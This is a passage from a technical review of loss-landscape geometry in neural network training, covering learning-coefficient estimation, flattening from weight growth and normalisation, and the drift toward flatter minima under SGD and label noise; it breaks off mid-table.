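Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by sampling parameters around the trained ones. The sampler takes small gradient steps on random batches, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the parameters back toward w*. Ideally, its samples have a density proportional to

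exp(−nβℓₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where β sets how strongly the loss restricts the samples and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

A single parameter with loss cw² and a negligible pull shows why this works. Its average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = ½ for any positive c. If the loss is cw⁴ instead, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = ¼.

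With a stronger pull, the constant no longer cancels. A quadratic direction with curvature h contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, roughly the settings that Hoogland and colleagues report for a language model, a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.48 to the estimate of λ, one with curvature 5 adds 0.25, and one with curvature 0.1 adds 0.01. The estimate can therefore fall because small curvatures shrink, even if the true λ stays the same.

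This may explain an odd result in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). For polynomials fitted on an interval, the estimates were below the theoretical value of half the degree, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. Probably, many changes to the coefficients barely affect the polynomial on the interval, and the estimator counts them as nearly flat. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients give the same function on a restricted interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical. For two linear layers with an intermediate width of r, the estimates followed the theoretical curve but were about 11% too low at r = 100.

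The sampler can also fail outright if its estimates diverge or don't settle, or if it escapes to a region with lower loss. Lau and colleagues found that the right step size varies across networks and across regions of the same network's parameter space. Using random batches removes the theoretical guarantee of an unbiased estimate, although *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found good agreement with a standard sampler on a small ReLU network. In *From Global to Local* (2025), samplers with adaptive step sizes performed better on deep linear networks, for which theory gives the exact coefficient.

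Measuring λ during training is also a problem because the theory defines it only at a minimum. Partway through a run, the samples may have a lower loss than the network they are centred on, w*, which makes λ̂ negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, compared several estimators on five networks trained on handwritten digits. The usual estimator averaged −3,161 after the first epoch and rose from 253 to 373 between epochs 40 and 100. An estimator that replaces the loss at w* with the lowest loss along the sampler's path instead fell from 117 to 91.

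Cai also used an estimator based on the variance of the sampled losses, which needs no reference loss. Its estimate fell from 801 to 559 over the same epochs, but rose from 180 to 228 after Cai subtracted the part due to batch noise. All five networks showed these opposite trends. So even the direction of an estimated late change in λ may depend on the estimator, and the change is hard to trust without checking it against other versions of the estimator.

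### Rises and falls in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used Lau and colleagues' estimator to follow two small transformers through training. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each sequence gave it pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule with added noise, and it had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed between sequences, so the model had to infer it from the examples in each one.

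They smoothed each curve of λ̂ and divided training into stages at its plateaus. They then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure.

| Model | Steps | Estimated λ | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Rises | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common longer sequences and uses position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
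| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Completes a circuit that continues repeated patterns |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Rises | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Weights in the final normalisation layer collapse toward zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |

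Hoogland and colleagues found no significant structural or behavioural change in the last stage of either run. The same early stages appeared with five different random seeds, but the language model's late estimates were too noisy to support any conclusions. The model's estimates clearly fell only once, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, in the middle of learning, and the researchers don't know why.

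The regression model's fall came much later and lasted 280,000 steps. The loss was still decreasing, though far more slowly than before step 40,000, so this was not movement along a valley of exactly constant loss. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapsed normalisation weights explain part of the fall, because the model's predictions came to depend on only a few internal dimensions, so changing many of the other parameters had little effect. The collapse resembles the vanishing neurons that Chen and colleagues counted in image classifiers.

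Hoogland and colleagues also estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace for the regression model, and these measures of curvature didn't follow the same course as λ̂. Both began to fall around step 20,000, while λ̂ was still rising. All three fell after step 40,000, but from about step 120,000 the curvature measures rose while λ̂ continued to fall, so for most of this late period the landscape became sharper even as the model became more degenerate by λ̂.

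Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse. They say a full theoretical account of the falling stages is still an open problem.

### Learning coefficients in grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. Grokking is therefore a natural place to look for changes in degeneracy at low training loss.

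Cullen and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all pairs as training data and the squared loss with slight weight decay. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that squared their inputs. The researchers tracked λ by estimating it repeatedly during training, and averaged the curves over 100 random seeds.

Training loss fell sharply early on, and training accuracy soon reached its maximum. The estimated λ and the Hessian trace then rose to a peak and fell together, while validation accuracy rose sharply. Among these measurements, the fall in the estimated λ comes closest to a growth in degeneracy at nearly constant loss, although a small loss can keep shrinking after accuracy has levelled off.

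After the network generalised, the estimated λ kept falling to a plateau, while the trace began to rise, much as curvature did late in the regression model's training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay simplified the network while sharpening the directions it still used, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

Lakkapragada also trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada estimated λ only before and after the transition, so the estimates can't show when the coefficient changed. Lakkapragada used them to test whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes, and the fit was weak.

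Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these can only be used to compare solutions. For a memorising network whose hidden weights stay fixed, they put λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, where p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden neurons. For a typical network that has learned useful features, they give K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is at most 27,136 for the memorising network and 80,896 for the feature-learning one, so the formulas do not predict the measured fall in λ. The comparison is uneven because the memorising formula counts only the output weights, while the feature-learning formula counts both layers.

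A trained network could have a lower λ if it used fewer distinct neurons. By the same formula, its λ would fall below the memorising bound only if it used at most 343 of the 1,024. But Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the network's width, which is evidence against a small solution with the remaining neurons redundant.

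## Flattening caused by growing weights

Growing weights can also flatten a network's loss surface while its predicted classes stay the same. Curvature can therefore fall even if training has not reached a structurally different or more degenerate solution. This flattening can result from the cross-entropy loss, the network's normalisation layers, or both.

### Confident predictions

Suppose a two-class classifier gives each example a score z, and the correct label y is 1 or −1. The margin, m = yz, is positive when the prediction is correct. The classifier gives the correct class probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The Gauss–Newton matrix weights each example by the second derivative of this loss, p(1 − p).

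| Margin | p | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

In a linear classifier, multiplying all the weights by 5 raises an example's margin from 2 to 10. The predicted classes stay the same, but the example's contribution to the curvature falls by a factor of about 2,300. For a large margin m, the loss and the curvature factor p(1 − p) are both close to e^(−m), so the curvature falls roughly in proportion to the loss.

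The residual term shrinks too, because its weight has size 1 − p. With more than two classes, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces p(1 − p), and all its entries approach zero as one probability approaches 1. This shrinkage causes the late drop in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues measured under cross-entropy. They note that once a network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can easily raise the margins on those examples by scaling up the last layer.

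### A minimum at infinity

Training data are separable if some setting of the parameters gives every example a positive margin. For a linear classifier, doubling the weights at such a setting doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite setting can be a minimum. The loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity. The same argument applies to a deep network that classifies all its training data correctly, because scaling up its last layer also increases every margin.

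With a single weight w and the input x = 1, gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w). Eventually the weight grows like log t, while the loss and the curvature both fall like 1/t, so training ten times as long cuts the curvature about tenfold. The loss has no minimum at any finite weight, so this flattening doesn't come from movement along a valley of minima.

Growing weights do not flatten the squared loss ½(f − y)² in this way. Its second derivative with respect to the output f is always 1, and it is lowest at f = y, so scaling the output beyond the target y raises the loss.

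In deep networks, larger weights also make the output more sensitive to the parameters, which raises curvature. Take the two-weight network with output ab, and suppose that a = b and the correct label is 1. The squared length of ∇f is a² + b² = 2m, so the nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix is

2m · p(1 − p).

This is 0 at m = 0, peaks at about 0.45 near m = 1.5 and falls to 0.0009 at m = 10, so a steady increase in the weights is enough to make curvature rise and then fall.

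Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, makes the general version of this argument. As the weights of a feed-forward network grow and drive the loss to zero, the derivatives of the outputs grow polynomially in the weights, but the loss falls exponentially. The exponential decay eventually outweighs the polynomial growth, so both the sharpness and the Hessian trace should shrink.

### Weight decay leaves classifiers sharper

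If large weights flatten the loss, weight decay should produce sharper classifiers. Granziol first tested this with logistic regression on handwritten digits, trained for 1,000 epochs. Sharpness was 12.26 without weight decay, 14.17 with some and 15.84 with more. Validation accuracy rose slightly, from 93.48% to 94.08%. The loss in this model is convex, so the runs can't have differed by ending up in separate basins.

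The differences were much larger in deep networks trained on CIFAR-100. In a 164-layer residual network, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian was 0.00005 without weight decay and 0.003 with it, although training accuracy was at least 99.89% in both cases. Validation accuracy was 73.12% without weight decay and 77.36% with it. In a wide residual network, sharpness was almost 30 times lower without weight decay, but validation accuracy was more than 5 percentage points worse.

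The effect of confidence is harder to isolate in these deep networks than in logistic regression because they use batch normalisation. Weight decay can raise the curvature of normalised layers even if the network's predictions don't change.

### Why normalised layers flatten as they grow

Because a normalisation layer rescales its inputs, multiplying all the weights that feed into it by a positive number c has no effect on its output. If this holds for all the parameters w, the loss satisfies

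L(cw) = L(w).

Differentiating both sides once with respect to w shows that the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. Differentiating again gives

H(cw) = H(w)/c².

Doubling the weights cuts every Hessian eigenvalue to a quarter while leaving the network's function exactly the same. A simple example is

L(x, y) = ½ y²/(x² + y²).

Every point on the x axis except the origin is a minimum with sharpness 1/x², so the sharpness falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.01 at x = 10. Scaling up the weights of a normalised network can make a minimum arbitrarily flat, whereas rescaling two ReLU layers against each other can't.

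Plain gradient descent moves the weights toward this flat end. As with any continuous symmetry, the gradient g is perpendicular to the orbit, which here is the ray from the origin through w. By Pythagoras, a step w′ = w − ηg therefore gives

‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The norm grows at every step unless the gradient is zero. Under SGD, each batch's loss has the same symmetry, so noisy steps also increase the norm. Under gradient flow, however, the norm is conserved.

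Suppose ‖w‖ = 10, ‖g‖ = 1 and η = 0.1. The first step raises ‖w‖² from 100 to 100.01. The gradient shrinks as the norm grows. If nothing else changes, ‖w‖² doubles and the curvature halves after about 15,000 steps.

Norm growth can contribute to late flattening only if the gradients stay large enough. The gradient vanishes and growth stalls when a full-batch run settles near a minimum, but in an SGD run whose loss levels off above zero, the batch gradients can keep increasing the norm. Residual networks usually contain normalisation layers, so norm growth may have contributed to the falling eigenvalues that researchers have measured in these networks under SGD.

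Each training step changes the direction of w by an amount proportional to η/‖w‖², the effective learning rate. A growing norm therefore affects that direction in the same way as lowering the learning rate while keeping the norm fixed, so this kind of flattening doesn't make the network any more stable than smaller steps would.

### How weight decay stops the growth

With weight decay of strength κ, each step first shrinks the weights:

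w′ = (1 − ηκ)w − ηg.

The squared norm then changes by about η²‖g‖² − 2ηκ‖w‖², and growth stops when

‖w‖² = η‖g‖²/(2κ).

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues derive a general balance condition for symmetries of this type. For overall scaling, this condition gives the same equation, but with the average squared batch gradient in place of ‖g‖².

If the gradient shrinks late in training, this balance point moves to smaller weights. The norm then falls and sharpness rises, even if the direction of w hardly changes. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) prove in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that, under certain assumptions, this continues until training reaches the edge of stability. Weight decay can therefore reverse the trend in sharpness without changing the solution.

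Lyu and colleagues remove this effect by measuring the largest Hessian eigenvalue at w/‖w‖, which they call spherical sharpness. Since H scales as 1/‖w‖², spherical sharpness equals ‖w‖² times the ordinary sharpness. In the example above, it is the same at every point along the x axis.

### Controls for confidence and scale

No single control removes every effect of scale.

| Control | What it removes | What can still lower the measured curvature |
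|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | The vanishing factor p(1 − p) | Norm growth and changes in relative layer size |
| Label smoothing, which gives wrong classes small target probabilities | The minimum at infinity | Rising confidence up to the new target, and weight scale |
| Dividing the class scores by their spread | The overall scale of the outputs | Weight scale, unless the measure also corrects for it |
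| Fixed total norm, in normalised networks | Growth of all the weights together | Confidence and changes in relative layer size |
| Parameter changes proportional to each weight's size | Rescaling that leaves the function unchanged | Confidence |

For example, with ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the best prediction assigns probability 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others. At the minimum, p(1 − p) for the correct class is then 0.082 instead of zero.

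In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested the last control in the table, adaptive sharpness. It is the rise in the loss when each parameter changes by an amount proportional to its size. Rescaling ReLU or normalised layers doesn't affect it. But for a linear classifier with no training errors, they found that adaptive sharpness fell toward zero when they scaled up the weights.

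Reducing every weight by 1% lowers a margin of 2 to 1.98 and raises the loss by about 0.0024. The same reduction lowers a margin of 10 to 9.9 and raises the loss by about 0.000005, roughly 500 times less.

They therefore also divided each example's class scores by their standard deviation across the classes, a method from earlier work. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) uses the same correction. This correction is too strong when there are only two classes, because it makes the margin of every correctly classified example exactly 2, so small parameter changes have no effect on the corrected loss.

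Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correction was needed for adaptive sharpness to clearly separate the models trained with random dropping of units or layers from those trained without it. Neither version of the measure predicted test error well. These comparisons are between finished networks, so they show how much output scale can matter but not how curvature changes during training.

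### A flatness measure that depends on confidence

Correcting only for weight scale can give misleading results. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive the exact Hessian trace for the last layer of a common type of image classifier. For one example it is

(Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) · ‖φ‖²,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j and φ is the vector of averaged features entering the layer. With ten classes, the first factor is 0.9 if the network gives every class the same probability. It is about 0.02 if the correct class gets 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. Taleghani and colleagues argue that the trace tends to fall during training mainly because of this factor, although changes in the features can also affect it.

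A related measure, relative flatness, also takes the size of the last layer's weights into account, so that rescaling one layer against another has no effect. Despite the name, lower values mean a flatter surface. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, uses a version equal to

‖W‖² · average of (1 − ‖p‖²)‖φ‖²,

where W contains the last layer's weights. Harwani points out that this quantity can change substantially when only the confidence changes and the classifier stays the same.

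If a two-class model has no biases in its last layer and a margin of 5 on every example, doubling W raises every margin to 10. This multiplies ‖W‖² by 4 but divides 1 − ‖p‖² by about 146, so relative flatness falls by a factor of about 37 without changing any predicted class. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) attach a similar condition to their own measure, a smoothed count of the Hessian's significant eigenvalues. They consider the measure reliable for a poorly calibrated model only if the model is not overconfident.

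Harwani also trained small transformers with cross-entropy on modular addition. In one setting, the average sharpness over five runs was 0.0021 without weight decay and 0.055 with it, although the spread among the runs with weight decay was as large as their average. Only the networks with weight decay generalised. This agrees with Granziol's results, but Harwani did not separate confidence from other effects of weight decay. Harwani reports sharpness divided by the squared parameter norm, which is not the fixed-norm correction, because doubling the weights of a fully normalised network would cut this ratio to a sixteenth.

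### Declines that remain after these controls

Lyu and colleagues controlled for both weight norm and confidence. They built a version of VGG-11 whose output didn't depend on the overall scale of its trainable parameters, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They also fixed the scale of the final outputs, which has much the same effect as label smoothing of strength 0.1. This raised the lowest possible loss from zero to about 0.094 and prevented the network from continually lowering the curvature of the loss by becoming more confident.

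The network classified all its training images correctly after about 680 steps. With weight decay, spherical sharpness kept falling for about 47,000 more steps, and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy eventually reached 84.3%. Without weight decay, spherical sharpness barely changed after the first few steps, and test accuracy stayed at 66.4%. In a smaller version of the experiment with 2,000 images, weaker weight decay slowed the decline in spherical sharpness but did not stop it.

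Another of their experiments used the squared loss, which removes the confidence effect. A model with batch normalisation and weight decay learned to reconstruct a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 800 of its entries. From about step 2,000, spherical sharpness dropped significantly. As it dropped, the model moved toward a low-rank solution, and the error over all entries fell from 1.12 to 0.013.

Spherical sharpness fixes the total weight norm but not each layer's share of it, and in a network with many normalised layers, each layer's weights can be rescaled separately. Suppose two layers each have a curvature of 1 at unit norm and don't interact. If their squared norms are 0.9 and 0.1, the larger curvature is 1/0.1 = 10. If both are 0.5, it is 2. Spherical sharpness could therefore fall fivefold just because the layers' norms became more equal.

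Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter correction that multiplies each layer's Hessian eigenvalues by that layer's squared norm, but they note that rescaling individual neurons can still change the result. Changes in the layers' relative norms may therefore explain part of the decline in VGG-11. They can't explain the gain in test accuracy, because such rescaling doesn't change any predictions.

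## How gradient noise moves training along a valley of minima

In the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it stops at the first point of the valley it reaches, whether that point is sharp or flat. Gradient noise breaks this conservation law and keeps pushing the parameters off the valley floor, and on average they return slightly further along it. The theory is most complete for training with fresh random label noise at every step, where the drift usually leads toward lower curvature. This drift is the main proposal for how flat directions could produce a late fall in curvature.

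### Noisy labels in the two-weight model

Take the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − y)²

with y = 1, but at every step add a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to y. Let r be the residual, which is ab minus the noisy label. One step of gradient descent gives

a′ = a − ηrb and b′ = b − ηra.

When we square both and subtract, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

a′² − b′² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

This formula is exact. The residual appears in it only as r², so positive and negative errors don't cancel out. As long as η²r² is below 2, every step with a nonzero residual reduces the imbalance between the two weights.

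Once ab is close to 1, r² is roughly δ². With η = 0.1 and r² = 1, each step multiplies the imbalance by 0.99, so it halves in about 69 steps. A run that starts at the minimum (2, ½) has an imbalance of 3.75 and a sharpness of 4.25. A minimum with imbalance c has sharpness √(c² + 4), so the sharpness falls to 2.74 after the imbalance halves once, 2.21 after it halves twice and 2.05 after three times. The sharpness approaches 2, the lowest in the valley.

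Without the label errors, the residual soon vanishes and the imbalance stops changing. If r starts at 1 and the sharpness is 4, r shrinks by about 40% per step, and the whole run reduces the imbalance by less than 2%. Finite steps alone therefore have little effect here, and a larger reduction requires noise that persists after the network has fitted the data.

### Why the average push leads to lower curvature

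In the earlier valley L(x, z) = ½(1 + z²)x², the slope along the valley, in the z direction, is zx². This is zero on the floor, where x = 0. Noise displaces x to both sides of the floor, so x still averages zero, but x² has a positive average, ⟨x²⟩. The slope along the valley therefore averages about z⟨x²⟩, and gradient descent moves z toward 0, where the valley is flattest.

For label noise, the random kicks along a direction with curvature h have variance η²δ²h, while each step also multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. The two effects balance when

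⟨x²⟩ = ηδ²/(2 − ηh),

which is about ηδ²/2 for a small learning rate. Steeper directions get stronger kicks but also pull the parameters back harder, so the displacement ends up nearly the same in all of them. As a result, the push along the valley depends on the sum of the curvatures. The average movement per step is

−(η²δ²/4) ∇T,

where T is the Hessian trace and ∇T is its gradient along the valley. One factor of η comes from the step size and the other from the size of the displacements. In the two-weight model, this formula gives the same halving time as the exact calculation.

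### Theorems on training after the loss reaches zero

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved the first general theorem of this kind in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). It covers smooth networks of any width and depth, trained by SGD with the squared loss and fresh noise added to the labels at each step. Near a point with zero training error, training moves in directions that reduce the average of ‖∇f‖² over the examples, where f is the network's output. For the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the label, this average equals the trace of the Hessian at zero training error, because the Hessian's other term is multiplied by f − y, which is zero there.

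If the trace has a slope along the valley at that point, then for a small enough learning rate η, training almost certainly moves a distance of order η^0.4 within η^−1.6 steps, and the trace falls by a similar amount. With η = 0.001 and all constants set to 1, training moves about 0.06 in about 63,000 steps. The theorem covers only this first short stretch of the valley.

The accompanying experiments show a fast fitting phase followed by a slow drift. In one experiment, Blanc and colleagues recovered a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error fell to zero quickly with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise, but fell to zero with it over a time inversely proportional to η². In another experiment, a small ReLU network first fitted a set of points on a curve and much later moved to a shorter, simpler curve. These results support the slow drift,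 but Blanc and colleagues tracked test error and curve length and did not directly measure the curvature of the loss.

One of their results connects the drift to redundant neurons. It covers only a tanh network with one hidden layer, of any width, that fits a single training example. At any local minimum of the trace within the valley, where the drift can settle, each hidden neuron either has zero activation and zero output weight or matches all the other active neurons up to a sign flip.

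**From a short stretch to the whole valley.** Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis by chaining many short stretches together. They proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a curvature penalty. The penalty has strength ηδ²/B, where B is the batch size, and each Hessian eigenvalue h contributes

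−(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + …

For small learning rates, this adds up to a quarter of the trace. As an eigenvalue approaches the stability limit 2/η, its contribution grows without bound. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 2 contributes 0.53, about a quarter of its value, but an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15, about four fifths of its value. At large learning rates, the noise therefore acts most strongly on the sharpest directions.

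The theorem requires smooth networks, a learning rate η safely below the stability limit and a starting point with almost zero loss. It guarantees that training reaches a stationary point of the penalised loss, which need not be the flattest minimum. If the batch size and label noise are fixed, the number of steps grows as 1/η raised to a power between 2 and 2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Damian and colleagues also tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had first memorised random labels and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then trained both with SGD, flipping each label with probability 0.2 at every step. The Hessian trace fell in both cases. The first network's test accuracy rose to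 the level of ordinary SGD, and the second's rose to within one percentage point of that level.

Growing confidence is an unlikely explanation for this decline in curvature, because very confident predictions incur a high loss when labels are randomly flipped. Growing weights are harder to rule out, because a ResNet-18 normally contains normalisation layers, and without weight decay the weights that feed into them can grow freely. The gain in test accuracy shows that the function changed, but not how much of the decline came with that change.

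*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the whole path of SGD along the valley over about 1/η² steps, as the learning rate η approaches zero. Its theorem holds for any kind of gradient noise. With label noise, the limiting path is deterministic and follows the negative gradient of the Hessian trace within the valley.

Noise of equal strength in every direction instead makes the parameters wander randomly along the valley, with a drift that lowers the product of the nonzero eigenvalues rather than their sum. Suppose these eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1 at one point of a valley and 5 and 1 at another. Label noise would push training toward the second point, which has the lower trace (6 compared with 10.1). Equal noise would push it toward the first point, which has the lower product (1 compared with 5) even though its sharpness is twice as high.

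Li and colleagues fully analyzed one case, a linear model whose coefficients have the form u² − v². From almost any starting point, label-noise SGD reaches the minimum with the lowest Hessian trace in the valley. If only k of the d true coefficients are nonzero, this solution recovers them from a number of examples proportional to k log d, while gradient descent starting with very large weights requires a number proportional to d.

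Their general theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth surface on which the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues is the same everywhere. This excludes some of the degeneracies in singular learning theory, such as the point where the two lines of minima of the loss w₁²w₂² cross. Damian and colleagues allow minima as flat as that of w⁴, but their proof then requires a smaller learning rate or larger batches to reach the same accuracy.

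### Noise from ordinary batches

Most training adds no noise to the labels, and the only noise comes from the choice of batches. With the squared loss, each example's gradient is its residual times ∇f. When the network fits every example exactly, all these gradients are zero, and so is the batch noise. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary SGD would therefore not have moved from their two starting points.

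*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* deals with ordinary batches before the noise has disappeared. Its authors, Wei and Schwab, assume that the loss is quadratic across the valley, that the displacements in the steep directions have settled into a steady state, and that the noise covariance equals (1/B)(1 − B/N) times the Hessian, where N is the number of training examples. To leading order, the average change in the trace per step is then

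−(η²/4B)(1 − B/N) ‖∇T‖².

This is never positive. It is zero for full-batch training, where B = N, and at points where the trace has no slope along the valley.

Wei and Schwab then tried to measure the effect in a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with batches of 500, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and smoothed labels. The trace measured directly would reflect both movement along the valley and displacement from its floor. To separate the two, they ran full-batch gradient descent from many states in each run until the training loss was below about 0.005. They checked that the loss stayed low on straight lines between neighbouring end points, which gave a connected path of 2,700 points for one network and 4,020 for the other.

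The Hessian trace fell on average along both paths, and it kept falling slightly even when the validation loss rose. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 gave the same result. In a further test, SGD started from a poor minimum, which was reached by training a network first with some of the labels shuffled and then on only the correctly labelled images. SGD moved the network away from that minimum, and both the trace and the validation loss fell.

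These are the most direct measurements of falling curvature along a valley, but they don't isolate the cause. They include no correction for weight scale, which matters in normalised networks. The full-batch runs used the same large learning rate, so they may themselves have moved the parameters toward flatter points. A loss threshold of 0.005 defines a narrow band around the valley floor, so the small remaining loss could still change along the path.

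Wei and Schwab tested two predictions of the valley model more cleanly. In a four-parameter example, the change in the trace of the Hessian was proportional to η², the square of the learning rate. In a network with 6,220 parameters, the sum of the negative Hessian eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss. The model predicts the second result because displacement from the valley floor bends the loss surface along the flat directions.

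The third assumption, that the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature, is only approximately true. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that the noise variance within a fully connected layer grows roughly as a power of the curvature. They derive bounds of 1 and 2 on the exponent, which was close to 1 for the squared loss and larger for cross-entropy.

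This does not reverse the drift in Wei and Schwab's model. Their second theorem covers noise that depends on curvature in other ways. If the noise follows a power law in curvature with a single exponent γ, the theorem implies that the drift lowers Σhᵢ^γ, where the hᵢ are the nonzero eigenvalues. This sum is the trace when γ = 1. A higher exponent gives the largest eigenvalues more weight, so the noise should act more directly on sharpness. However, the power laws differ from layer to layer, so the drift may lower curvature in one layer while raising it in another.

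With general noise, training may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which ordinary SGD circles through the valley forever.

**A valley with a slight tilt.** A real valley is rarely exactly level, and the slope of the loss can outweigh the push from the noise. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, analysed the loss

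L(x, y) = ½ε · 8x² + ½(8 − 2x² + x⁴)y²,

where ε is small. The valley runs along y = 0. Its lowest point is at x = 0, where the curvature across it is about 8, but the flattest points are at x = 1 and x = −1, where the curvature is 7.

The noise comes from shifting the loss surface randomly at each step, with strength s. Near x = 0, the tilt pulls the parameters inward with a strength proportional to ε, while the noise pushes them outward with a strength proportional to 2ηs. Training therefore stays at the sharper minimum until ηs exceeds about ε/2, which is 0.0005 for ε = 0.001. The search takes longest near this threshold. Above it, more noise leads to flatter points and reaches them faster, until the noise becomes so strong that training diverges.

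### A penalty on squared gradients

A different calculation gives the drift without following individual displacements. A gradient step of size η on a batch is almost the same as following gradient flow for a time η on a slightly modified loss. Averaged over batches, the modified loss is

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) · average of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²,

where L_B is the loss on one batch. Ziyin and colleagues call this the entropic loss in *Neural Thermodynamics*. The extra term penalises large batch gradients. At a minimum of L, the full gradient is zero, so only the variation between batches contributes.

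In the two-weight model with label noise, the batch gradient is r(b, a), so the penalty near the valley is about (η/4)δ²(a² + b²), which is proportional to the sharpness. Gradient flow on F then shrinks a² − b² by a fraction η²δ² per step, which matches the exact calculation to leading order.

Moving along most symmetry orbits changes the penalty but not L. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, when weight decay is also allowed, the only continuous symmetries that can remain in F are those that preserve the length of the parameter vector, such as rotations. Rescaling one layer against another does not preserve this length, so the valley floor is no longer level in F. Discrete symmetries, such as swapping two neurons, also remain.

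Without weight decay, a minimum of F in a ReLU network requires the average squared batch gradient to be the same for every layer, and the same for each neuron's incoming weights as for its outgoing weights. In the two-weight model, the squared gradients are r²b² and r²a², so they are equal when a² = b². Weight decay instead favours equal squared weights. When gradient noise and weight decay both act, training ends between these two conditions.

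Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the batch gradients grew after they cut the learning rate at epoch 100. F predicts this growth because a smaller η weakens the penalty. They argue that only the entropic loss can explain it. But a lower learning rate also raises the stability limit, which lets training enter sharper regions with larger gradients, so the growth doesn't establish that the weaker penalty is the cause.

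### When label noise makes the minimum sharper

The penalty measures gradient fluctuations, which are proportional to curvature only in special cases. The theorems for label noise all assume a single output. With several outputs, some labels can be noisier than others, which can reverse the drift.

Suppose a linear network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and has to copy each input to the matching output. The inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j, with all other weights zero, so a perfect fit requires aⱼbⱼ = 1. The Hessian trace is

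2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²).

If the labels have noise variances δ₁² and δ₂², the average squared gradient for a single example is

(δ₁² + δ₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(δ₁²b₁² + δ₂²b₂²).

When the two variances are equal, this is proportional to the trace, so training drifts to the flattest solution. If the second label has much less noise, b₂ hardly adds to the gradient fluctuations but still adds just as much to the curvature. Training can then reduce the fluctuations by making b₂ large and a₂ small. With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0.1, b₂² ends near 7.1 and a₂² near 0.14.

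| δ₁/δ₂ | Trace where the penalty is lowest | Lowest trace in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
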